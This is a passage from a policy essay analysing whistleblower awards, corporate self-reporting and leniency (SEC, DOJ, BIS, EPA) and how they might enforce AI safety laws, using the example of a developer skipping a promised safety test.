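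Whistleblowers must wait for the investigation, the penalty, its collection and a decision on their claim before they receive any money. The investigation alone took roughly four years in each of the Cadence and Applied Materials cases. Even after an award is approved, payment can take a while. The SEC's fund paid whistleblowers about $170 million in fiscal 2025, of which at least $105 million must have gone toward awards from earlier years.

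The SEC's total whistleblower awards fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. The number of recipients hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so the average award shrank. The decline is weak evidence of how much misconduct there was, because a few large cases can dominate a year's total. But a potential informant who reads about it may reasonably expect a smaller reward.

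### Do awards bring in more reports?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of reported corporate frauds, described earlier, found that employees exposed about 17 percent of them. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the US government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. These lawsuits matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In the study, employees exposed 41 percent of health care frauds, compared with 14 percent of frauds in industries where such lawsuits were not available.

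The difference is large, but health care is unusual in other ways: it may leave better records, for example, or employ more people with a professional duty to speak up. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to isolating the effect of money by comparing federal appeals courts that differed in how favorably they treated whistleblowers' claims under the same act. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer, and joined and settled larger shares of the suits. If the additional suits had been mostly worthless, those shares should have fallen.

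Awards therefore seem to bring in more useful information. The penalty totals that supporters often quote are weaker evidence of this. *Issue Brief*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, credits the SEC program with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. But some of those cases would have succeeded without a paid informant, and some informants would have come forward without an award.

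### More reports or fewer violations?

A whistleblower program can bring in more reports without deterring violations. The number of reports is the number of violations multiplied by the chance that someone reports each one. Suppose companies commit 100 violations a year and informants report 10 percent of them. If awards double the chance of a report and companies respond by committing only 70 violations, reports rise from 10 to 14. If they still commit 100, reports rise to 20. Reports increase in both cases, so an agency that sees only the reports cannot easily tell whether awards deterred violations or just exposed more of them.

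To show deterrence, researchers need a sign of misconduct that does not depend on informants and a group of companies that the program did not affect. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to paid informants with companies already exposed under state laws, for which Dodd-Frank changed less. The estimated likelihood of accounting fraud fell more among the newly exposed companies, as it would if the program deterred fraud.

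IAPS likewise concludes from the wider research that the SEC program reduced fraud in financial reports, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance programs, but it calls the effect on violations understudied and its conclusion tentative. This caution is justified because Dodd-Frank introduced many other rules at about the same time, and any measure of hidden fraud is indirect. A similar study of AI developers would be much harder, because listed companies publish detailed quarterly accounts that researchers can search for suspicious patterns, and nothing comparable exists for AI safety tests.

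The best available evidence suggests that awards increase reporting and, less certainly, that they deter violations. This evidence comes from programs in which the penalties, and therefore the awards, could be very large.

### What motivated 30 whistleblowers?

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) studies individual whistleblowers instead of totals. Beri and Baker drew a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes researching each case, using interviews and news reports where possible. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Some percentages below are ranges because the sources left some cases unclear.

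| What Beri and Baker looked for | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Fear of retaliation as a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Actual retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |

At least nine in ten of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80 percent of the insiders were executives or mid-level employees. Most first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Half reported it internally first, but at least 83 percent eventually reported it outside the organization. This suggests that many were willing to let their employer fix the problem and turned to outsiders when it didn't.

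The two researchers acknowledge a serious limitation of their sample, which consists of famous people whose reports succeeded. It leaves out employees who discovered wrongdoing and said nothing, the people an award is supposed to persuade. Someone with a strong enough conscience may report without an award, so a sample of people who came forward will contain many such people even if most silent employees would have responded to money.

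Another reason the 27 percent figure probably understates the potential of awards is that only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The high rate of retaliation could overstate the usual risk, since retaliation makes a case more newsworthy. The low share who sought anonymity, 13 percent, is an even poorer guide to whistleblowers in general, because an anonymous informant is unlikely to become famous.

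For an AI law, the most useful finding may be that people doubt anyone would act on a report. An employee who doubts this sets s close to zero, so even a very large award is worth little to them. A regulator could raise s by answering informants promptly, hiring staff who understand the evidence and publicizing the cases it wins.

### Would awards produce false reports?

An employee who holds a grudge or wants an award might falsely accuse a developer. Beri and Baker point out that compliance depends less on the number of false reports than on the chance that one succeeds. The earlier formula for mistaken punishment shows why. Suppose awards raise the chance of punishing a violator from 10 to 20 percent, but also create a 2 percent chance of punishing a developer that complied. The penalty needed to deter a $200 million gain still falls from $2 billion to $1.1 billion. If both chances rose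 by the same amount, the penalty needed would stay at $2 billion.

Agencies discourage false reports in several ways. The SEC requires whistleblowers to swear that their information is true, and it barred five people from its program in fiscal 2025 for filing frivolous award claims. Informants also earn nothing unless the case succeeds.

Honest mistakes are more likely to be a problem for AI laws. If a company promises "appropriate" testing in its framework, an employee may sincerely believe that it broke its promise when a court would disagree. Beri and Baker suggest an advisory body that helps potential whistleblowers judge whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. This body could also reduce the number of weak cases that reach the regulator.

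### Would employees stop reporting problems internally?

Companies object that employees will take a problem straight to the government, or let it grow to increase the penalty, instead of telling someone who could fix it at once. IAPS reports that three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first tried internal channels, which is somewhat reassuring. The SEC encourages this by raising awards for internal reporting and reducing them for delay.

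Three-quarters is a high share, but it might have been higher without awards, so it does not show that awards have no effect on internal reporting. Even if awards do reduce internal reporting somewhat, an AI regulator might find the tradeoff worthwhile, because an internal report helps only if the company acts on it. In the example, the people who would receive the report may be the ones who decided to skip the test.

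### Would the agency cope with the tips?

Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort through the tens of thousands of tips the SEC receives each year. A slow response wastes good information, and informants who hear nothing may warn others not to bother reporting.

BIS has too few investigators for the leads it already gets. IAPS argues that insiders would provide better leads, with documents and context that save investigators' time, and notes that BIS's funding rose by 23 percent for 2026. Better leads help an agency that currently has to choose among vague ones, but each good lead still takes years of work.

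An AI regulator should have less trouble with the volume of tips, since it would supervise only a few companies. A lack of expertise is more likely to be the problem. The regulator would need people who can tell whether a missing file means that a test was never run, and a state attorney general's office may not have them.

### Could money weaken moral motives?

Rewards may discourage people who would otherwise report wrongdoing out of conscience, because they dislike being paid for it or fear that colleagues will think they did it for the money. Economists call this crowding out. A 2023 literature review by Wallmeier, which Beri and Baker cite, finds that experiments on this effect have produced conflicting results, but that rewards make people more likely to report overall.

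In one study, 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act gave integrity, justice and altruism as their most important motives, although they could receive 15 to 25 percent of what the government recovered. Large awards evidently did not stop morally motivated people from coming forward. However, people may prefer to describe their motives this way, and the study could not include anyone whom the money put off. A law could let whistleblowers decline the award or give it to charity, which would remove most of the reason for discomfort about taking the money.

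### What do AI laws offer whistleblowers?

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. In the running example, the act clearly covers the staff who should have run the test. It does not cover a salesperson who heard about it, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any law.

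The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect a wider group, including contractors. It would cover reports of dangers to public safety even where no specific law forbids the conduct. People who suffered retaliation could seek to get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous tips in November 2025. Since August 2026, EU rules against retaliation have also protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

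None of these laws pays whistleblowers an award. They only offer protection, which might be enough for someone with a strong conscience, but that protection is incomplete. A researcher who wins a lawsuit over dismissal may have spent years on it, and other developers might quietly avoid hiring them. Beri and Baker expect whistleblowers in AI to face serious social consequences because the industry is small and close-knit.

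An employee might already be able to claim an award under securities law. A developer that lies to investors about its safety tests may violate that law as well as SB 53. The SEC could then pay the informant, and SB 53's cap on penalties would not apply to the securities violation. The false statement must have mattered to investors, so securities law would not cover every skipped test.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

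Congress has come closer to rewarding people who report smuggled AI chips than people who report unsafe AI models. On May 22, 2026, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner announced that the Senate had unanimously passed a bill to create an award program at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, informants could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fine BIS collects and would not have to be American citizens. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and would have to update the informant at least every 90 days.

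Because BIS can fine a company twice the value of an illegal sale, an informant could receive up to 60 percent of the sale's value. An award from Applied Materials' $252.5 million fine would have been between $25 million and $76 million. In April 2020, a credit manager at Cadence was puzzled by a customer. If the manager had investigated further and gone to BIS, the award might have been between $9.5 million and $28.5 million of Cadence's $95 million civil penalty, and BIS might have prevented some of the later sales.

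The awards would be less effective against small foreign dealers. These dealers may have no assets that BIS can reach, and a whistleblower promised 30 percent of a fine gets nothing if the fine can't be collected. IAPS acknowledges this problem but argues that many of the relevant server makers and distributors are large companies with business in the United States. Insiders also sometimes come forward without payment. In March 2025, an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people over $390 million worth of servers.

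The U.S. House version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as Representative Tom Kean introduced it, requires BIS to pay an eligible person, while the Senate version only permits it to. A discretionary award lowers s, since an informant has to trust the agency to choose to pay years later. But the House version pays nothing unless the fine exceeds $1 million, and the Senate version has no such minimum. BIS's civil penalties in fiscal 2025 averaged about $245,000, so most would probably have been too small to qualify under the House version.

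Both versions also largely exclude people who learned about a violation through compliance or internal audit work. The idea is that these employees already have a duty to deal with violations and shouldn't profit from failing to do so. They become eligible if they told a supervisor or a senior compliance officer at least 120 days earlier, or if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that reporting was necessary to prevent significant financial harm.

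An AI safety law that copied this exclusion could deny rewards to the staff most likely to know about a missing test. The exception for financial harm also fits poorly when the danger is a biological weapon. SB 53, by contrast, gives its special protection to employees who work on safety risks. A better rule for AI would make safety staff eligible for rewards once they have reported a problem internally, with a much shorter wait than 120 days if the company is about to release the model.

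The bill's future in the House is uncertain. A House committee approved its version in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In June, Kean proposed attaching it to the annual defense bill in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. In August, three conservative groups wrote to House leaders to demand that the final defense bill include several chip measures. Semafor named three of those measures, and this bill was not among them. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

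### Thirty percent of a small fine

Copying the SEC's percentages into SB 53 would accomplish little. Thirty percent of the act's $1 million maximum penalty is $300,000, and under the SEC's rule there would be no award at all, because the rule applies only to sanctions of more than $1 million. The table shows what a 30 percent award would be worth to the senior researcher at the time of reporting, assuming a 25 percent chance of receiving it, a five-year wait and a 10 percent discount rate. By comparison, the researcher's expected loss was $2 million.

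| Penalty | 30% award | Value at the time of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the maximum per violation under SB 53 | $300,000 | $47,000 |
| $3 million, the maximum for a later violation in New York and Illinois | $900,000 | $140,000 |
| $252.5 million, BIS's fine for Applied Materials | $76 million | $12 million |
| €300 million, the EU maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover | €90 million | €14 million |

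The EU's fines are large enough to fund serious awards, but it doesn't pay whistleblowers any. In the American states, even an award of the entire fine would be too small for the researcher in this example. Pay in the industry can be far higher than in the example. Sam Altman, whom Beri and Baker cite, said that Meta offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

A small fine also limits what whistleblowers can achieve. Even if an informant made punishment certain, the developer would gain $200 million and pay $1 million. Raising the penalty would increase both what the developer loses and what the informant earns. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 10 to 30 percent unless the sanctions are large enough to provide the extra incentive.

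### Could awards be independent of the fine?

If legislators won't raise the fine, they could pay whistleblowers with money from another source, such as a yearly fee on large developers. A law might offer $5 million for a report that proves a developer skipped a promised safety test. If the program paid two such awards a year and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million a year.

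However, Beri and Baker point out that if the award is larger than the fine, the company and the informant could agree to break the law, pay the fine and share the rest of the award. A $5 million award and a $1 million fine would leave them $4 million. A large developer would hardly risk its reputation for that amount, but an employee acting alone might secretly skip a test they were responsible for, then report the company to collect the award. A law with fixed awards would have to deny them to anyone who caused the violation, and investigators would have to establish who did.

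Legislators could avoid most of this problem by compensating whistleblowers for what they lose, including unvested shares. Nobody would profit from staging a violation, because the payment would only replace what the informant had lost. In the example, full compensation would reduce the researcher's expected loss from $2 million to almost nothing, so an ordinary award of $300,000, or conscience alone, might be enough to persuade the researcher to report.

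Both versions of the chip bill promise double back pay to victims of retaliation, which would partly achieve this. But back pay may not cover unvested shares, and an employee has to win a lawsuit to get it. A public fund could pay a whistleblower's salary during the case and, if the developer loses, recover the money from it. The fund could also compensate for lost shares at the price investors paid in the company's latest funding round. That price might be far above what the shares are eventually worth, particularly if the report damages the company, so the law would need to fix the valuation date in advance.

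## When does a company report its own violation?

A company that expects an employee to report a violation has a reason to report it first. Suppose the developer's board learns that managers skipped the promised biological-weapons test. It can tell the authorities, or run the test quietly and hope that nobody talks. If it cares only about money, it will report if

R < d × F

R is everything the company would lose by reporting, F is everything it would lose if the authorities found the violation themselves, and d is the chance of losing F, reduced to account for the delay.

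If the fine is $100 million, the chance of detection is 10 percent, the fine would come three years later and the discount rate is 10 percent, the expected cost of staying silent is $100 million × 0.1 / 1.1³, or about $7.5 million. Reporting would be cheaper only if the authorities reduced the fine by more than 92 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of detection.

| Chance of detection | Cost of silence at a 10% discount rate | Reduction needed | Cost of silence at a 30% discount rate | Reduction needed |
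|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.5 million | 92% | $4.6 million | 95% |
| 25% | $18.8 million | 81% | $11.4 million | 89% |
| 50% | $37.6 million | 62% | $22.8 million | 77% |
| 90% | $67.6 million | 32% | $41.0 million | 59% |

Disclosure programs get few reports where detection is rare, which is where authorities need them most. Even waiving the whole fine may not persuade a company to report, because it usually still has to give up its profit from the violation. If that profit was $50 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent, a company that stays silent expects to lose about $11.3 million (7.5 percent of $150 million), while reporting would cost it $50 million.

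Investigations add to the cost of reporting. The law firm Steptoe cites data from Stanford Law School showing that the average publicly disclosed FCPA investigation lasts about 39 months and costs about $62 million. A company that stays silent pays for such an investigation only if the authorities catch it. A simple case probably costs less than the average, and a responsible company would spend some of the money even if it didn't report, to find out what went wrong.

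The incentive to report also weakens over time. Suppose a violation carries a $100 million fine, the detection rate is 5 percent a year, the limitation period is five years and the discount rate is 10 percent. On the day of the violation, the expected cost of staying silent is $17.6 million. If the board discovers the violation three years later, the company can be fined for only two more years, and the expected cost falls to $8.6 million.

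Companies do sometimes report, partly because the penalty F can include much more than a fine, such as a criminal conviction or the loss of a license. Some directors also think reporting is right. But the managers who broke the rule have a strong reason to argue against reporting, since the company would have to name them to cooperate with prosecutors.

### Does leniency weaken deterrence?

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a lower penalty for companies that confess doesn't have to make violations more attractive. If staying silent costs a company $7.5 million on average, the authorities can set the penalty for reporting at $7.5 million, or a dollar less to give the company a reason to report. A company considering a violation then expects to lose the same amount whether or not it plans to confess, so deterrence is unchanged.

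The authorities save money because they don't have to track down the companies that confess. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, since they pay $7.5 million for certain instead of facing a small chance of losing $100 million. However, the authorities have to keep investigating the companies that don't report as thoroughly as before. If they cut back, the expected penalty for staying silent falls and companies stop reporting.

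Self-reporting saves a regulator the most work when the harm is obvious but the culprit is unknown, as when oil washes up on a beach. It would save less for a skipped safety test, because the regulator would still have to check every developer that reported nothing. The greater benefit for AI would be speed, since a developer that confesses can run the missing test at once, before the model hurts anyone. *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 1999) added this advantage to the theory.

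To deter a deliberate violation and still get a report if one happens, the penalty for reporting must be larger than the gain and smaller than the cost of silence:

g < R < d × F

For the developer that gains $200 million from an early launch, with d at 17.6 percent, the penalty for a self-reported violation can both deter the violation and induce a report only if F exceeds $1.1 billion, the same minimum as without a disclosure program. Leniency therefore can't make a law deter violations if its penalties are too small. Under SB 53, with F at $1 million, the penalty for a self-reported violation would have to be above $200 million to deter the violation and below $176,000 to induce a report.

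### Why might a company avoid looking for violations?

A company has to find a violation before reporting it. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Arlen pointed out that strict liability for employees' crimes can discourage companies from looking. Monitoring deters employees from committing crimes, but it also produces evidence the government can use against the company.

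Suppose employees commit ten violations a year, the authorities punish 10 percent of them, and each punished violation costs the company $10 million. The company expects to pay $10 million a year. An internal audit program would cut the violations to six a year, but its records would raise the chance of punishment to 30 percent. The company would then expect to pay 6 × 0.3 × $10 million, or $18 million a year, plus the cost of the program. It therefore saves money by not running the program, even though the program would prevent four violations a year.

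Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, proposed making the penalty depend on how the company polices itself. The company would start with a high penalty and earn separate reductions for monitoring its staff, reporting what it found and cooperating with investigators. Even a company that did all three would face some penalty, so that it still gained by preventing violations.

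In the example, the law could keep the $10 million penalty for companies without an audit program and reduce it to $3 million for those with one. The company would then expect to pay $5.4 million a year with the program and $10 million without it. It would pay $900,000 on average for each violation it found but didn't report, so it would report if the penalty for a reported violation were lower than that.

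The separate reductions give a company that has failed at one duty a reason to perform the next. For example, a developer with poor monitoring that happens to discover a missing test should still gain by reporting it.

Federal prosecutors already consider compliance programs when they decide how to treat a company. The Department of Justice (2026) extended this practice to AI on December 3, with guidance on how prosecutors will judge the programs of companies that develop or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI. One of the officials who announced the guidance said companies should use real-time monitoring and independent testing, among other measures. The guidance could give developers some reason to look for problems, but it concerns federal crimes, and skipping a test promised under a state law is not in itself a federal crime.

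### What does the Justice Department offer?

Before 2016, a company that reported its own foreign bribery could only guess what it would get in return. In April 2016, the Justice Department launched a pilot program with published terms for cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). It made the program permanent in 2017 and has since improved the terms twice for companies that report. The table is based on the history in *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026).

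| Year | Cases covered | Best outcome for a company that reports | Largest fine reduction if it reports but is still penalized | Largest fine reduction if it does not report but cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Foreign bribery | Eligible for a declination | 50% | 25% |
| 2023 | All corporate cases in the Criminal Division | Presumption of a declination | 75% | 50% |
| 2025 | All corporate cases in the Criminal Division | Certain declination, if there are no aggravating circumstances | 75% | 50% |

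To earn a declination, the company must also cooperate fully, fix the problem and hand over its profit from the violation. In March 2026 the department issued a similar policy for all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Under that policy, a company that reports in good faith but narrowly misses the conditions gets a 50 to 75 percent reduction in its fine.

The reporting condition helps explain why the department moved toward complete forgiveness. Steptoe cites an estimate that 41 percent of companies in FCPA matters reported themselves. Karpoff and colleagues put the chance that a bribing company faced an enforcement action at 6.4 percent. Together, the two figures suggest that a company that stays silent has only about a 4 percent chance of being caught. With the OECD's average wait of 7.3 years and a 10 percent discount rate, staying silent about a violation that carries a $100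 million fine would have an expected cost of $2 million in present value. Reporting would be cheaper only if it reduced the fine by more than 98 percent. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different samples.

One likely reason a company reports its own violation is that it faces a higher than average chance of being caught. An employee may have complained, a foreign newspaper may have started asking questions, or a buyer may be about to examine the accounts.

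The department has also made silence cheaper. In 2016, a company that kept quiet, was caught and then cooperated had to pay at least 75 percent of the minimum fine under the sentencing guidelines. Since 2023, it could pay as little as 50 percent. For a minimum fine of $100 million, with a 10 percent chance of detection and a three-year wait, that lowers the expected present cost of silence from $5.6 million to $3.8 million. In practice, the difference has been smaller. Andrews and colleagues found that no company that failed to report in time received the full 50 percent reduction in an FCPA settlement under the 2023 policy. The chemicals company Albemarle, which waited about nine months to report, received a 45 percent reduction.

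Rod Rosenstein, then Deputy Attorney General, said in November 2017 that the Justice Department had received 30 voluntary disclosures during the 18 months of its foreign bribery pilot program, compared with 18 in the previous 18 months. The department declined to prosecute in seven cases under the pilot. The increase in disclosures is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and an increase in bribery could also explain it.

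The 2026 policy had produced at least three declinations by July, though no full count is available. The first went to Balt, a French medical device company that had violated the FCPA, and another went to the engineering company Bosch. Campus Eye Management, an optometry business, was the first healthcare company to receive one, according to Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy*.

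### What happens if an employee reports first?

A disclosure normally counts as voluntary only if the Justice Department doesn't yet know about the misconduct and isn't about to find out. So if an employee complains to the company and then goes to the government, the company could lose its chance of a declination before it has worked out whether the complaint is true.

When the Justice Department began paying whistleblowers in August 2024, it therefore added an exception. A company that discloses a violation within 120 days of an employee's internal report can still earn a declination, even if the employee reached the department first. The 2026 policy keeps this rule, according to the National Law Review.

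The deadline comes when staying silent has become much more expensive for the company. If an internal complaint raises the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent, the cost of silence in the first example rises from $7.5 million to $37.6 million. Whistleblower awards and leniency for companies therefore reinforce each other, because a company has more to gain by confessing if it expects its employees to be paid for reporting.

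The rule has little effect when an employee goes straight to the government, because the 120 days never start. It also gives the company four months in which it knows about the problem and the public doesn't. That delay may be reasonable for a bribe paid years ago, but it would be too long for an AI model that is already on sale and might help someone make a weapon.

### How does BIS treat disclosure and silence?

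BIS has its own guidelines for civil penalties, which it revised in September 2024. They set a starting penalty that depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether BIS considers the case "egregious".

| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to half the value of the transaction | Up to the full value |
| Egregious case | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

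Disclosure therefore halves the starting penalty. Under the reporting condition, that is enough to justify reporting only if d exceeds 50 percent. With a three-year wait and a 10 percent discount rate, this requires a chance of detection above about 67 percent. Few exporters can believe their chance of detection is that high.

BIS has tried to close the gap by raising the penalty for silence. It announced in 2023, and wrote into the 2024 guidelines, that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. If that made an ordinary case egregious, the starting penalty could rise from the full value of the sale to twice that, and d would have to exceed only 25 percent.

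A larger penalty for knowingly failing to report a violation encourages reports without making the original violation cheaper, as deeper discounts for reporting would. But BIS can impose that penalty only if it detects the violation and proves that somebody knew about it and chose to say nothing. The need to prove knowledge gives managers another reason not to put their doubts in writing.

### Bosch: $36 million for $72 million of sales

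The Bosch case of June 2026 shows what a company can gain by reporting its own violation. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of Bosch's German subsidiaries sold Huawei about $72.4 million in sensors and automotive software without a license. The products were made outside the United States, but US rules covered them because the equipment used to make or test them was based on American technology.

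A compliance employee in Germany had confused this rule with a different one about American components, and told managers in August 2020 that no license was necessary. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but its American export compliance team was mainly two people, one of whom worked on export controls only part time.

Several outside companies gave Bosch reason to doubt the advice. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), a supplier explained the rule in writing within days and repeated the warning when Bosch's answer didn't address it. A prospective supplier raised the rule again in June 2023 and described the record $300 million fine that BIS had just imposed on Seagate for selling to Huawei. The head of the sensor subsidiary concluded that this supplier was unsuitable. The fine did not deter the managers, who believed that the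 rule didn't apply to them, and the sales continued for another 15 months.

Bosch eventually investigated the sales and reported them to both BIS and the Justice Department before it had finished its inquiry. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, and BIS imposed a civil penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the sales. Bosch also agreed to give up its $11.4 million profit, but the two agencies credited each other's payments, so it paid $36.2 million in total, which is about 3.2 times the profit and 0.04 percent of its annual revenue.

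The Department of Justice's (2026) declination letter does not protect individuals, and it lets prosecutors reopen the case if new information changes their assessment. According to the letter, Bosch also added 66 employees to its trade compliance staff, an expense it might have avoided by staying silent.

Applied Materials is the closest comparison to Bosch, since its staff had also misread a rule. According to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), the government discovered that case itself. Applied paid twice the value of the sales in question. At the same rate, Bosch would have paid $145 million, so reporting may have saved it about $109 million if BIS would otherwise have caught it. Considering the fine alone, Bosch was right to report only if its chance of being caught and fined otherwise, discounted for delay, was above 25 percent.

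Disclosure may well have been in Bosch's interest. Several suppliers had written to Bosch about the rule, so some of the evidence was in other companies' files. A criminal case or the loss of export privileges would also have threatened a business with $90 billion in revenue. But the prosecutors' decision not to charge Bosch may have mattered less than it appears. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation, and Bosch maintains that its mistakes were not willful. Prosecutors also closed their investigation of Applied without charges, even though Applied had not come forward.

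### Do disclosure programs reduce violations?

The best evidence of deterrence comes from price-fixing cartels. Since 1993, the first member of a cartel to confess to the Justice Department before an investigation begins has automatically escaped prosecution, while the others can still be prosecuted. Each member therefore risks being reported by its partners as well as being caught by the government. In a cartel of five, if each of the other four has an independent 5 percent chance of confessing in a given year, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one will.

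Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied every cartel case that the department brought over 20 years. The number of cartels discovered rose soon after the new policy began, then fell below its pre-policy level. Better detection would explain the rise, but the later fall suggests that companies were forming fewer cartels. Miller estimates from a model that the policy reduced the formation of new cartels by 59 percent and raised the detection rate by 62 percent.

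Nobody can count secret cartels, so these figures depend on the model. Fines for price-fixing also rose during the 1990s. Still, the pattern over time is better evidence than a count of confessions.

An AI developer that skips a test alone has no partner who might report it first. Its employees could play a similar role if they could earn an award for reporting, but present AI laws don't provide one.

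The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a program closer to the AI case, because most of its participants are single companies reporting their own violations. Under its 1995 audit policy, revised in 2000, the agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. A company without systematic audits can get a 75 percent reduction of that part. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

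Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. The reporting condition predicts this, since a recent inspection makes silence look riskier. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, found that facilities that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less, which freed inspectors for other work.

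The improvement is weaker evidence that the policy worked, because facilities that choose to confess may already have been trying harder. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under the policy with those that the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often involved paperwork than pollution. An AI disclosure program might likewise attract many reports of late documents and few of skipped tests.

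### Safe harbors for AI developers

A safe harbor is a legal promise not to punish someone who meets certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. They want the safe harbors to be narrow enough to avoid leaving a gap in liability. This protection would mainly cover the people doing the testing, and would not determine what happens to a developer when an auditor discovers a missing test.

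Developers that fear what a thorough audit would find may choose a shallow one, for the reason Arlen gave. A safe harbor for audit findings could remove that fear, but an unconditional one would invite abuse. A developer could skip the test, launch two months early, and then ask an auditor to find the problem it already knew about. It would keep its $200 million and pay no penalty.

One solution is to treat mistakes and deliberate violations differently. If a company missed a test because two teams each thought the other had run it, the company didn't weigh a gain against a penalty, so leniency would weaken deterrence only a little. The law could waive nearly the whole fine if the developer reported the problem within a few weeks and ran the test immediately. The company would still have some reason to prevent such mistakes, since it would have to interrupt its work and admit the error publicly.

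A developer that deliberately violates a rule should lose at least its head start. A regulator could make it withdraw the model for two months while it runs the test it skipped. The developer would then lose about as much as it gained by launching early, so it would confess only if it stood to lose even more by staying silent.

Deliberate violations are hard to distinguish from mistakes because every company will describe its violation as a mistake. An auditor would need to find out who approved the release and what they knew. A generous safe harbor would therefore be easier to defend once auditors can read internal records and interview staff.

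A federal declination would not solve the problem for a developer that violates a state law. According to Andrews and colleagues, a company that reports only to a state government generally doesn't qualify for one. A federal declination also doesn't bind California's Attorney General. SB 53's penalty section doesn't guarantee a lower penalty for a developer that reports its own violation, though the court can consider how severe the violation was.

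OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face hack, and California's lawsuit over it may further discourage voluntary disclosure. The hack had an outside victim, so it would probably have become public anyway. But a developer whose violation is known only to its staff could reasonably conclude that disclosure leads to lawsuits. A published leniency policy would at least let the developer compare reporting the violation with staying silent.

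### What changes when reporting is mandatory?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make developers report critical safety incidents, so silence about an incident is itself a violation. If Fₙ is the penalty for failing to report, the company reports when

R < d × (F + Fₙ)

A large Fₙ can make reporting worthwhile even without a discount on the fine for the original violation. In the first example, d is only 7.5 percent, so a company that would be fined $100 million even after confessing would report only if the two penalties together exceeded $1.33 billion. If confessing halved the fine, about $665 million would be enough.

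Under SB 53, the expected penalty for staying silent is far smaller. With two penalties of $1 million each and a 17.6 percent chance of detection (d), it is about $350,000. A developer would probably spend more than that on lawyers and public relations after reporting a serious incident.

Mandatory reporting also forces somebody to make a decision by a deadline, and a manager who might have put off dealing with a problem has to break the law to keep quiet. Failing to report can be easier to prove than the original violation. People may disagree about whether a framework required a particular safeguard, but an email describing an incident, followed by 15 days without a report, is fairly clear evidence.

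An incident report can expose an earlier violation. If a model helps someone attempt to make a biological weapon, investigators will first ask for the results of the required safety test. A developer that skipped the test has more to lose by reporting the incident than one that ran it, so the developers with the most serious problems have the strongest reason to hide them. A law could reduce the penalty for skipping the test if the developer reported the incident on time, but keep it larger than what the developer gained by launching early.

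Mandatory reporting can also conflict with programs that reward voluntary disclosure. Under the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* of 2025, a disclosure doesn't count as voluntary if the company already had a duty to make it to the department. A duty to report to a state office would not seem to disqualify a developer, but a future federal law that required incident reports to the Justice Department could.

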